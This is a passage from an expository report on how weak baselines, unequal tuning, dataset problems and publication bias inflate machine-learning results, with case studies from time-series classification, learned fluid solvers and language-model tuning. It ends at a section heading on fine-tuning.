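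If smoothing explains the gain, the baseline was weak, because it could have been given smoothed data too. The curators estimate that an hour spent tuning the smoothing, the window or the number of neighbours would improve the baselines on at least several datasets. They ask anyone who credits a gain to some property of a method to test that claim by removing the property and checking whether the results get worse, or by adding it to an unrelated method and checking whether that method improves.

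### Significance tests across many datasets

Researchers who run several methods on the whole archive need a way to summarise the resulting large table of scores. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006) set out the approach that most of the field adopted. He recommended tests based on ranks rather than average accuracy, because error rates on different problems may not be comparable and a single extreme result can dominate the average.

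To compare two methods, Demšar chose the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the methods on each dataset by size, ignoring sign, and adds up the ranks separately for each method's wins. His worked example compares two versions of the same decision-tree program, C4.5, one with a hyperparameter set to zero and the other with it tuned over nine values. Over 14 datasets, the tuned version wins ten times, loses twice and ties twice. The rank sums are 93 and 12, with the ties split evenly. For 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 5% level, so the two versions differ significantly. That correctly answers the question Demšar asked, but it also means we can't tell from a significant result whether a new method is better or was just tuned more.

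For more than two methods he recommended starting with the Friedman test. With m methods and n datasets, we rank the methods from 1 to m on each dataset and let Rᵢ be the sum of method i's ranks. If the methods are equally good, every sum should be close to n(m+1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they stray from this:

S = 12 / (nm(m+1)) × Σ [Rᵢ − n(m+1)/2]².

If the methods do not really differ, S follows approximately a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A large S shows that some methods differ, but a second test is needed to identify which. Many researchers used the Nemenyi test, which compares two methods' average ranks over all datasets. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili pointed out in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) that these averages depend on which other methods are in the table.

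This gives an advantage to anyone who submits several versions of a new method. Suppose a new method A and an old method B each win on 10 of 20 datasets, and the researchers include three slightly weaker variants of A. When B wins, A comes second. When A wins, its variants take the next three places and B comes last. A's average rank is then 1.5 and B's is 3. With five methods and 20 datasets, any difference above 1.4 is significant under the Nemenyi test with the usual correction, so A is rated significantly better than B although they are tied. Most of the 43 classifier papers in the 2013 survey had included several variants of the new method, though this doesn't show that any of them used this test. Benavoli and colleagues also found the problem in real data. They tested one pair of classifiers alongside each of the ten possible choices of two others from a pool of five. The pair differed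 significantly in seven of the ten cases, although its scores never changed.

They recommended running a Wilcoxon test on each pair instead, because its p-value depends only on the two methods. Five methods make ten pairs, so a correction for multiple tests is necessary. The archive's curators use the Holm correction, which compares the smallest of the ten p-values with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

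Researchers usually show the outcome in a critical difference diagram, which Demšar introduced. It places the methods along a line by average rank and uses a bar to join those that don't differ significantly. The diagram is compact, but it doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are, and adding or removing other methods can change the order.

The Texas sharpshooter plot addresses another weak argument, made in many papers, that a new method is useful for certain kinds of data because it wins on some datasets and loses on others. Such a method is only useful if we can tell in advance which kinds. The plot is named after a man in a story who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. For each dataset, it shows the gain expected from the training data alone against the gain on the test data. A method that wins where we expected a win from the training data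 is useful even if it loses elsewhere, because we would know when to use it.

### The bake offs

In *The Great Time Series Classification Bake Off*, Bagnall, Bostrom and colleagues (2016) tested 18 recently published methods under the same conditions, rewriting them all in one programming language and running them on the archive's 85 datasets. They redrew the training and test sets 100 times for each dataset because results from a single split can be misleading. Another researcher's DTW scores had once differed from theirs by as much as six points on some datasets because they had rounded the data to six decimal places and he had rounded to eight.

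They also found errors in the data. Most papers reported a DTW error of 17.9% on the Coffee dataset, which most new methods easily beat. But that figure came from data that had not been normalised (rescaled so that each series has the same average and spread). On normalised data, DTW makes no mistakes.

The 18 methods were compared with two baselines: rotation forest, a general-purpose classifier that ignores the order of the points, and DTW with a tuned window. Nine methods were significantly more accurate than both, and three were significantly worse than both. Some of the significant gains were small. Weighted DTW, a variant that penalises large shifts, was on average only 0.2 points more accurate than ordinary DTW, but the difference was significant because a test over so many datasets and repetitions can detect tiny differences. The best method, COTE, was about eight points more accurate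 than both baselines.

The researchers had invented COTE themselves, which they called "a little embarrassing". They had also worked on the runner-up and contributed 40 of the 85 datasets, so this was not a neutral comparison. However, they took more care over the rivals than most inventors do. They followed the published search ranges as closely as possible, allowed up to 100 settings per method, chose among them by validation on the training data, and consulted the inventors of other methods where they could. Even so, a method called learned shapelets came out significantly worse than DTW, and its inventor thought this was because their version lacked his adjustment of the learning rate. COTE's lead is too large for such details to explain easily, but the method combines 35 classifiers, including DTW itself, and needs an enormous amount of computing.

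In *Bake off redux*, Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023) repeated the exercise with newer methods on the 112 datasets whose series have equal length, this time with 30 random splits. They replaced the Nemenyi test used in 2016 with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and the Holm correction. HIVE-COTE 2, a descendant of COTE, had the highest average accuracy at 89.1%, followed by MultiROCKET-Hydra at 88.4%. DTW averaged 75.6%. They also criticised deep learning papers for comparing new networks with other networks "often set up as weak straw men". They had to change the published code of one method, GRAIL, because an early step had access to the test data.

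By then, researchers had been developing HIVE-COTE for over five years and judging each change on these same datasets. Middlehurst and colleagues worried that this had unintentionally tailored the method to the archive, so they assembled 30 more datasets. On these, HIVE-COTE 2 was no longer significantly better than MultiROCKET-Hydra or three other methods. This is weak evidence of tailoring, because a test on 30 datasets misses differences that a test on 112 would find. Also, only 11 of the 30 were new to the archive, and 15 came from the part of it that earlier comparisons had skipped. On all 142 datasets, HIVE-COTE 2 and MultiROCKET-Hydra were significantly better than the other six finalists.

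### Where the datasets came from

All these comparisons take the archive's tasks as given. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) audited the 128 datasets, tracing each to its source to find out what the original study investigated, where the labels came from, and whether the test series were independent of the training series.

The title refers to an experiment that recorded the airway pressure and blood pressure of 52 pigs before and during induced bleeding. Doctors would like to detect internal bleeding early. In the archive, however, the task is to tell which of the 52 pigs a recording came from. Altogether, the auditors judged that 52 of the 128 datasets, or 41%, don't pose a real prediction problem. They sorted them into four groups, with five datasets in two groups each:

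| What the classifier has to predict | Datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A detail of the recording | 13 | Whether Italian electricity demand is from the cold or the warm half of the year |
| Which person, animal or device produced the series | 14 | Which of 52 pigs |
| Something other than what the source study asked | 13 | Whether a power reading covers a whole house or the sum of two appliances |
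| The category in a simulated or staged demonstration | 17 | Whether an actor is drawing a replica gun or pointing a finger |

The last example is GunPoint, which the curators staged in 2003 and which has since appeared in over a thousand papers.

The auditors also found leakage between training and test data in 41 datasets, or 32%. In 17 of these, at least one test series is an exact copy of a training series. The other 24 leak in other ways, for instance by including recordings of the same people in both sets when the task is to classify recordings of new people. Another 65 datasets had too little information to check. Copies can raise scores noticeably. In Crop, 16% of the test series also occur in the training set. MiniRocket, a fast modern classifier, gets 99.2% of these right and 72.2% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 77%.

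Half of the real tasks use sequences that aren't recorded over time, such as the outline of a leaf or the spectrum of a food sample, which leaves 38 real problems with time series. Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2025), in *Revisit Time Series Classification Benchmark*, had already tested how much the order of the points matters by shuffling the points of every series in the same way. Accuracy barely changed on roughly a third of the 112 equal-length datasets. A classifier can do well on those by looking at the values in fixed positions, which wouldn't work on a continuous recording where nobody has cut out and aligned the relevant piece.

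Some of the audit's verdicts are debatable. The auditors fault three datasets because the source study aimed to identify people by their gestures, while the archive's task is to recognise the gesture. But recognising gestures is useful too. AI agents drafted and cross-checked the records, and the auditors settled the cases where the agents disagreed or were unsure. The auditors accept that the archive is still reasonable for comparing algorithms, but they object to treating a high rank on it as evidence that a method will work in practice.

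Testing on the full archive stops researchers from picking favourable datasets, but the curators had already picked the 128 it contains, partly by what interested them and what they could get. They acknowledged this in 2018, explaining that they had no brain scanner but could produce any number of image outlines with a cheap camera or flatbed scanner. A method that is good at outlines therefore gets a higher average rank than it would on a more typical mixture of problems, even if its inventors report the results honestly.

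Related datasets also make the p-values from significance tests too small. The pig experiment supplies three datasets, one for each kind of pressure, and the tests treat them as three independent problems. Suppose a method wins on eight of ten independent problems. The sign test gives p = 0.11, which isn't significant. In the extreme case where each problem appears in the archive three times with the same outcome, the method wins 24 times out of 30 and p falls to 0.001.

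Swelam and colleagues want researchers to select tasks by their origin and to split the data as a real application would. Researchers would again be testing on a subset, but for a reason that others can check and that doesn't depend on any method's score. They would still have to commit to the subset before running their experiments, because several subsets from the audit are defensible, such as the 76 real tasks, the 38 recorded over time, or those with no known leakage.

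## Machine-learned solvers for fluid equations

Users of the UCR archive can at least check their baselines against published scores. In computational physics, researchers usually choose and run the baseline themselves, and it is often a program whose settings trade speed against accuracy.

Machine-learned fluid solvers solve partial differential equations, which relate a quantity's rates of change in space and time. The Navier–Stokes equations, for example, describe how fluids flow. Most of these equations can't be solved with an exact formula, so standard numerical methods divide space into a grid and time into short steps and compute an approximation. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

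Many researchers have tried to solve fluid equations faster with neural networks. They typically run a standard solver many times and train a network to reproduce its output. A fast network would help engineers who need thousands of solutions, for instance to compare designs. Dozens of articles have reported that networks are faster than standard methods, sometimes by a factor of a million.

Nick McGreivy built such networks for his Princeton doctoral thesis, *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), and concluded that the approach was less promising than he had first believed. He and his adviser, Ammar Hakim, then published the review of weak baselines and reporting biases mentioned at the start of this report.

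### Two rules for a fair comparison

McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules, one of which was that the network and the standard method should be compared at equal accuracy or equal runtime. Many researchers instead time the less accurate network against the highly accurate solver that produced its training data.

If a comparison ignores accuracy, running the same solver on a coarser grid counts as a speedup. The time needed to solve the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations on an n × n grid grows roughly as n³, because the grid has n² points and a finer grid needs proportionally shorter time steps. The same program therefore runs about 4³ = 64 times faster on a 64 × 64 grid than on a 256 × 256 grid, but its results are less accurate.

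The paper that introduced the Fourier neural operator, one of the most cited of these networks, used data that were computed on a 256 × 256 grid and thinned to 64 × 64. It reported that the network needed 0.005 seconds for a solution and the standard solver 2.2 seconds on the fine grid, a factor of 440. It did not coarsen the standard solver's grid to the point where the solver's accuracy matched the network's. Similar-looking solutions aren't enough for a fair comparison, because a coarser standard solution often looks much the same too.

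The second rule is to use an efficient numerical method as the baseline. A team at Google reported that, at equal accuracy, its learned solver for two-dimensional flow was 40 to 80 times faster than a finite-volume method, which tracks what flows between neighbouring cells. But a pseudo-spectral method, which represents the flow as a sum of waves, is much better suited to this problem. McGreivy and Hakim found it more than 80 times faster than the finite-volume baseline on a graphics processor. Members of the Google team had already tried a pseudo-spectral baseline and published the unfavourable result.

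### Sixty weak baselines in 76 articles

McGreivy and Hakim searched until April 2023 for every article that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy such as grid resolution, with that of a standard method. Of 358 candidates, 82 qualified. Of those, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, four reported doing worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

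Of the 76 comparisons that the machine-learned solver won, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. In 25 of these, the numerical method was inefficient. The only fault in the other 35 was that they did not compare the methods at equal accuracy. Two more comparisons were doubtful and 14 were fair. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains, and none had a headline speedup above fivefold, while the unfair ones included speedups of 32,253 times and a million times.

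The verdicts involve judgement, especially about which methods count as efficient, and McGreivy and Hakim gave articles the benefit of the doubt when they were unsure. They also emailed every article's authors and received 15 replies, covering 23 articles. Seven respondents agreed, six disagreed and two supplied further information. McGreivy and Hakim then changed six of the 76 entries. The search was partly informal and may have missed little-cited articles, but a few omissions would not change the overall findings.

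They blame the inefficient baselines partly on a lack of expertise. Many machine-learning researchers don't know which numerical method is best for a given equation, and numerical analysts seldom publish benchmarks that would help them choose. Lack of expertise is a weaker excuse for comparing solvers at unequal accuracy, because anyone who can run a solver can usually coarsen its grid.

### Ten comparisons run again

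For ten of the articles, McGreivy and Hakim ran a stronger baseline themselves. In seven cases it beat the network.

| Equation | Reported advantage of machine learning | Result with a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2D Navier–Stokes (Fourier neural operator) | Up to 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D Navier–Stokes (a related network) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| 2D Navier–Stokes (Google's solver) | 40 to 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
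| 1D advection (DeepONet) | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' | Grid 4 to 8 times coarser | 2 to 4 times fewer unknowns |
| 1D Burgers' | Up to 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| 1D Burgers' and wave | Much faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 2D Poisson | 2 to 3 times faster | 1,000 times slower |
| 2D Poisson | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

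DeepONet, a network that maps one function to another, was tested on the advection equation, ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a shape carried along at speed c. The original baseline, a second-order finite-difference method with 100 grid points in space and 100 steps in time, took 9 milliseconds on one processor core. DeepONet was 24 times faster, taking about 0.4 milliseconds.

McGreivy and Hakim replaced the baseline with a discontinuous Galerkin method, which represents the solution in each grid cell as a polynomial. With quadratic polynomials, halving the cell width cuts the error on a smooth solution by a factor of about eight, compared with four for a second-order method. Thirteen cells were therefore enough for similar accuracy. Each cell needs three coefficients, so the program tracked 39 numbers instead of 100. It ran in 0.06 milliseconds on a laptop, 150 times faster than the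 old baseline and about six times faster than DeepONet, which McGreivy and Hakim round to ten times.

The exact factor means little, because the computers differed and the starting shape was only similar to the original. But the new timing would have to be wrong by a factor of six for DeepONet to be faster.

The ten cases don't show that 70% of all such results would reverse. McGreivy and Hakim mainly chose highly cited articles on one- and two-dimensional problems with regular shapes, where standard methods are easy to run well. They also knew the standard methods better than most of the original authors did. This helped them test for weak baselines, but a neutral comparison would require equal familiarity with the standard and machine-learned methods, which they didn't have.

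### Looking for missing failures

Even a fair count of published articles would miss failures that went unreported. To estimate how often authors report failures, McGreivy and Hakim took 400 articles that cited the Google solver and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. If 1.3% of such abstracts were purely negative, a random sample of 232 would contain at least one about 95% of the time.

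This sample was not random, though, since people who cite a well-known success may be unusually hopeful about the approach. Refinement before publication also raises the share of positive results, as it does with the new classifiers. The count is therefore consistent with publication bias but does not prove it.

McGreivy had unpublished failures of his own. His 2025 essay *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype* describes how he tried a physics-informed neural network, or PINN, in 2019. A PINN adjusts its parameters until its answer satisfies the equation, instead of learning from a solver's output. The method had worked on the examples in the article that introduced it, but McGreivy found that it needed extensive tuning on a different simple equation and failed on slightly harder ones. A friend at another university said he had also failed to get good results. McGreivy presented his results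 only on a poster at an obscure conference.

PINNs also provided what McGreivy and Hakim call a natural experiment. Researchers generally know that PINNs are much slower than standard methods at this kind of problem. McGreivy and Hakim found 60 articles that used a PINN on a fluid-related equation and checked its accuracy against a standard solver the researchers had run themselves. These researchers must have noticed the difference in speed, yet only five of the 60 articles (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 of the 76 articles (80%) that claimed an advantage.

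This contrast overstates the bias because McGreivy and Hakim chose the two groups differently. They included articles in the review only if they compared speed, so all 76 did. Only seven of the 60 PINN articles compared speed, and five of those seven (71%) mentioned it in the abstract. Among articles that report speed, the two groups hardly differ. The stronger evidence of bias is that the other 53 PINN articles left out a comparison their authors could easily have made. Some authors may have been hiding a weakness and others may have thought it too well known to mention, but either omission would mislead readers who don't know the field.

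McGreivy and Hakim acknowledge that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof. As further evidence, they note that some authors gave runtimes for some equations but not others, and that three articles had a stronger baseline in the main text than in the abstract. The review covers only fluid-related equations with well-defined starting and boundary conditions, so its percentages may not hold for solid or quantum mechanics, or for inverse problems, where researchers infer unknown causes from measurements.

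### When accuracy falls as studies grow

These counts don't measure how far published scores exceed true performance. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, tried to estimate this gap for programs that diagnose brain disorders from scans or speech. There, studies with more participants report lower accuracy on average. More training data should improve a program's accuracy or leave it unchanged, so something else must be raising the accuracy that small studies report.

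Saidi and colleagues considered two causes. One is publication bias. The other is overfitting, which here means that researchers adjust a program using the same data they test it on, so that it partly learns the quirks of those data. They model the accuracy y that a team obtains with n participants as

y = A + αn^β + w.

Here A is the accuracy that the field would approach with unlimited data. Since α and β are negative, αn^β is a shortfall that shrinks as n grows. The term w is random with a normal distribution. Its mean, ζ/√n, is the average gain from overfitting, and its standard deviation is σ = c/√n. A team publishes only if y exceeds a threshold γ, which can be lower for larger studies. If μ is the average of y before this selection, the average published accuracy is

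μ + σφ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (γ − μ)/σ.

As before, φ is the normal density, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of teams that publish. The table uses one set of values from a simulation by Saidi and colleagues (A = 0.78, α = −1.24, β = −0.76, ζ = 0.45, c = 0.5). The thresholds, 80% for the small study and 78% for the large one, were added for illustration.

| | 100 participants | 1,000 participants |
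|---|---|---|
| True average accuracy | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Added by overfitting | 4.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Added by publication bias | 4.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Average published accuracy | 83.6% | 79.6% |

True accuracy rises by three points while published accuracy falls by four. Overfitting raises all the scores together, whereas a threshold removes the low ones and so also reduces their spread. Saidi and colleagues therefore distinguish the two biases by choosing the values that best match both the average and the variance of the published scores.

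The method recovered the true curve from data generated with its own equation, but that tests only the fitting. In a harder simulation, 20 teams used the test data to help choose input variables, then trained different programs, and only scores above a threshold counted as published. The method came close to the true curve there too. Both simulations used the sharp publication threshold that the method assumes.

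Real literature offers fewer checks. Saidi and colleagues compared their estimates of A with three large studies:

| Disorder, diagnosed from brain scans | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Participants or samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 88% (84–96%) | 91% | 85,721 |
| Schizophrenia | 73% (70–81%) | 80% | 1,100 |
| Autism | 87% (80–93%) | 75% | 1,026 |

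The autism result falls below the interval. Saidi and colleagues take this as a sign that the large study's program could be improved, but it could equally mean that the estimate is still too optimistic. If a low result is always explained the first way, it can't count against the model.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that all studies in a field follow one learning curve. A small study may recruit similar patients at a single hospital, while a large one combines data from varied patients and scanners at many hospitals. The larger study then has a harder task, so its accuracy could be lower even without overfitting or publication bias.

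The threshold is another weak point. Saidi and colleagues estimate it from the lowest published score among studies of neighbouring sizes. Some score is always the lowest, so the method will find a threshold even if every study was published. This hardly matters with many studies of similar size, but with two or three it can lead to a large false correction. The method also has trouble when β is close to −0.5, because the learning term and the overfitting term then shrink at the same rate and it can estimate only their sum. It can still estimate the limit A, but not how much of a small study's score is due to overfitting.

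The falling trend is therefore a useful warning sign, but the corrected accuracies are only rough estimates. The method needs many studies of the same task with very different amounts of data, and it doesn't detect weak baselines. It would help little with fluid solvers, where most of the problem lies in the comparison.

### Replies and later comparisons

Johannes Brandstetter, lead author of one of the ten articles that McGreivy and Hakim retested, replied in the same journal with *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers* (2024). He accepted that making fair comparisons was a problem and called for harder benchmark problems. Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells machine-learned simulations, expects networks to do better on complex industrial tasks. Stephan Hoyer, who leads a Google team that had reached similar conclusions, said the review summed up why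 he had moved on to weather and climate.

Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, tested this kind of network against well-chosen standard solvers on three problems, including the air pressure on the surface of a car. Stuart is one of the inventors of the Fourier neural operator, so the comparison was not neutral, but it followed both of McGreivy and Hakim's rules and their recommendation to plot error against computation for many versions of each method. When a moderate error was acceptable, the networks were faster on all three problems, by roughly ten times for two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow. At higher accuracy, the standard solvers did better. For flow through porous ground, eight times as much training data only reduced the network's error from 0.92% to 0.49%, while the standard solver's error could be reduced further by using a finer grid.

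These results leave out the cost of training, which a user has to recover over many solutions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, worked out when that happens. If producing the training data and training the network take a total time C, and each solution takes time t with the standard solver and t/s with the network, the network saves time only after

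N = C / (t − t/s)

solutions. In one application of the Fourier neural operator, its inventors needed 30,000 solutions. At 2.2 seconds each, the standard solver would have taken just over 18 hours. The network needed only two and a half minutes, but data and training took 12 hours, so the 440-fold speedup shrank to a factor of 1.5. The break-even point was about 20,000 solutions.

Even this estimate uses the original baseline. McGreivy and Hakim's stronger baseline took about 0.035 seconds per solution, only seven times as long as the network. If that speed held for this application, 30,000 solutions would take about 18 minutes and require no training.

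Equal accuracy can also be difficult to measure. *Neural Emulator Superiority* (Koehler and Thuerey, 2025) showed that a network can be more accurate than the solver that produced its training data. A coarse solver makes systematic errors, and a network may be too simple to copy all of them or may accumulate them more slowly. Scoring such a network against its own training solver counts its improvements as mistakes. A fair test needs a reference that is more accurate than both the network and the solver.

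Some researchers now make much more careful comparisons than those in the review, and *Generative AI in Turbulence* (2026) uses the review as a standard example of how weak baselines produce exaggerated claims. It is less clear whether ordinary practice has changed. The count of 60 in 76 covers articles up to April 2023, and a few careful studies are not enough to estimate the current share. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that none of the main benchmark collections combined strong standard solvers, fast approximations built from earlier solutions, and tests on unfamiliar conditions. Which method performs best can also depend on the collection. The Fourier neural operator beat U-Net, a network originally designed for images, on all 11 tasks in one collection, 43% of those in another and 20% of those in a third.

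McGreivy and Hakim also proposed that journals accept studies before the results are known. Funders, they suggested, could pay for challenge problems that existing methods cannot solve, like those in the protein contest CASP, where there would be no weak baseline to beat.

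## Retuned baselines: LSTM language models and LoRA fine-tuning

The fluid solvers lost much of their lead when McGreivy and Hakim replaced the baseline with a better method. Sometimes, though, the baseline method is good enough and only its settings are poor. Language-model researchers found this in 2017 and again in 2026, both times by tuning an old method as carefully as its newer rivals.

### Three recurrent networks and one tuner

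A language model predicts the next word or character of a text from what came before. In the mid-2010s most language models were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry forward a summary called the state. The standard design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997 and uses gates to control what the state keeps. By 2016 several newer designs had beaten it, including the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and one found by neural architecture search (NAS), in which a program tries thousands of designs.

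Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, objected that researchers had tested these designs with different code and different amounts of computing. They retrained all three with the same automatic tuner, which picks new settings based on earlier scores. It adjusted the learning rate, the penalty on large parameters, the share of parameters used to represent words, and several kinds of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data. In each comparison, all the models had the same total number of parameters.

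They measured success by perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of the N words in the test text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/60 has a perplexity of 60, as if it were guessing among 60 equally likely words. Lower is better.

| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier papers (24 to 28 million parameters) | Penn Treebank, retuned (24 million) | Wikitext-2, retuned (24 million) |
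|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by 10.7 points, compared with 3.2 for the RHN and 4.3 for NAS. Melis and colleagues think the RHN improved little because its inventors had already tuned it well, which is hard to avoid while developing a method. Even an LSTM with only 10 million parameters reached 59.6, better than all three earlier results. Another team, working independently around the same time, got an LSTM with 24 million parameters down to 57.3.

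The LSTM's lead over the RHN is solid. Retraining with new seeds moved the scores by roughly 0.4 or 0.5 points, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable. The lead over NAS on Penn Treebank is less convincing, because they tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but NAS with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and NAS 59.7, which is a tie. On Wikitext-2, which is about twice the size, the one-layer LSTM won by 3.9 points. The NAS design was selected for its performance on Penn Treebank, so it may have suited that dataset in particular.

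On a third dataset, Enwik8, where models predict characters, the LSTM and the RHN performed almost equally well and NAS did slightly worse. None of them matched the best published RHN, probably because Melis and colleagues trained their models for only about a tenth as long.

Copying a baseline's settings from another dataset can also make it perform much worse. Earlier papers had tested on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did the same with their 24-million-parameter LSTM, its perplexity was 76.3 instead of 65.9. That difference is larger than the gap between any two of the retuned designs.

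The tuning took a lot of computation, with about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. A simple grid with five values for each of its six settings would have needed 5⁶ = 15,625 trials. (Melis and colleagues give the figure as nearly 8,000, which is 6⁵.) They couldn't rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs. They asked researchers to report when a method has many new hyperparameters or works only in a narrow range of settings. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) proposed a new recurrent design and used the same procedure to tune both it and the plain LSTM.

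### The expected best score for a given tuning budget

Most research groups can't run 1,500 trials for every method, and a method that needs that many may not suit someone who can only run ten. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed reporting the expected best validation score after n trials, for every n up to the number run.

Suppose a researcher tries B settings at random and sorts the validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If we draw n of these scores at random, allowing repeats, the chance that none of them is above vᵢ is (i/B)ⁿ. The expected best score is then

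E(n) = Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of the n scores. The calculation reuses scores the researcher already has, so it needs no extra training, and it doesn't assume a normal distribution.

In an invented example, methods P and Q have five trials each. P scores 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, while Q scores 50, 62, 70, 73 and 75. If n = 3 trials are drawn at random with replacement, the chances that each score is the highest drawn are 0.008, 0.056, 0.152, 0.296 and 0.488, from the lowest score to the highest. Weighting Q's scores by these chances gives an expected best score of 0.4 + 3.5 + 10.6 + 21.6 + 36.6 = 72.7.

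| Trials | P, 2019 formula | Q, 2019 formula | P, corrected | Q, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 73.0 | 72.1 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.5 | 73.9 |
| 4 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 74.6 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 |

P is the better choice by the 2019 formula for anyone who can run at most three trials, but a paper that reported only the best scores would show Q ahead, 75 to 74.

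Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They ran 50 trials each of a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) and a convolutional neural network, both rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-point scale. Logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to about ten trials, and the network was better after that. They also estimated how many trials it would take to match the scores in published papers. For the paper that introduced the DGEM model, they estimated about 20 trials for DGEM but only two for the simplest baseline. With many trials, all the models in that paper did substantially better than their published scores.

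Papers rarely give enough detail for readers to check this. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the range of settings searched.

Comparing two methods after the same number of trials can still be unfair. In the sentiment example, one trial took 39 seconds on a graphics card for the network and 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Popular methods also benefit from years of experience about which settings are worth trying, and no one can quantify that benefit. Dodge and colleagues point out that these problems don't affect a result in which a new method with a small tuning budget beats a baseline with a large one, because more tuning of the new method wouldn't change the conclusion. The LSTM, with its 1,500 trials,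 is a good baseline for such a comparison.

The table's two corrected columns use a formula from *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020). They proved that the 2019 formula gives results that are too low on average whenever n is more than one, because it can count the same trial more than once in a set of n. Their formula uses only sets of n different trials. There are ten ways to choose three of Q's five trials. The best score is 75 in six of them, 73 in three and 70 in one, so the expected best is 0.6 × 75 + 0.3 × 73 + 0.1 × 70 = 73.9. This puts Q ahead with three trials, whereas the older formula put P ahead. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in a simulation based on two real document classifiers. With 25 trials per classifier, the older formula on average picked the wrong winner for budgets of 20 to 25.

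Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their formula was biased but still recommended it, because the unbiased one varies more from sample to sample. They ran 100 trials each of a stronger and a weaker text classifier, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of these trials and used each formula to pick the better classifier. The unbiased formula was wrong more often. However, they only tested budgets equal to the number of trials drawn, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score drawn and is least stable. With all 100 trials the formulas gave very similar curves, so the choice matters little when the number of trials run is much larger than the budget being estimated.

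### Hyperparameter deception

All these curves depend on which settings the researcher let the search try. *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "hyperparameter deception" for cases where two reasonable searches support opposite conclusions.

Their example compares two optimizers, Adam and the simpler SGD (stochastic gradient descent), on recognising objects in small photographs. An optimizer is the rule that turns training errors into parameter changes. Following a well-known earlier study, they first tuned only the learning rate and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and SGD performed better. When they also tuned ε, a constant in Adam that people usually leave alone, the two performed equally well.

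Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient plus ε. When ε is enormous, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam moves much like SGD with momentum. In a follow-up search, Cooper and colleagues settled on values of ε between 10¹⁰ and 10¹², so it isn't surprising that the two optimizers performed alike. One could therefore object that this wasn't really a test of Adam. Whether a researcher includes such values in the search determines which optimizer wins.

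Significance tests don't reveal this problem, just as they don't reveal unequal tuning. Cooper and colleagues instead define when a way of comparing methods is safe, using a logic of possibility and belief. For a claim p and a limit t on computing time, they require

¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p).

Nobody with computing time t should be able to choose some searches that reliably make us believe p and others that reliably make us believe the opposite.

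They then built a cautious version of random search on this idea. It draws many small samples from a large set of runs and accepts a conclusion only if most of the samples support it. With 200 runs per optimizer, 79% of the samples supported the conclusion that SGD was not better than Adam, so a researcher would accept it at a 75% threshold but draw no conclusion at 80%. The formal guarantee covers a stricter version of the procedure and assumes that the allowed searches don't differ too much. The guarantee only rules out contradictory conclusions, so an accepted conclusion can still be wrong.

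### Ten ways to fine-tune a language model

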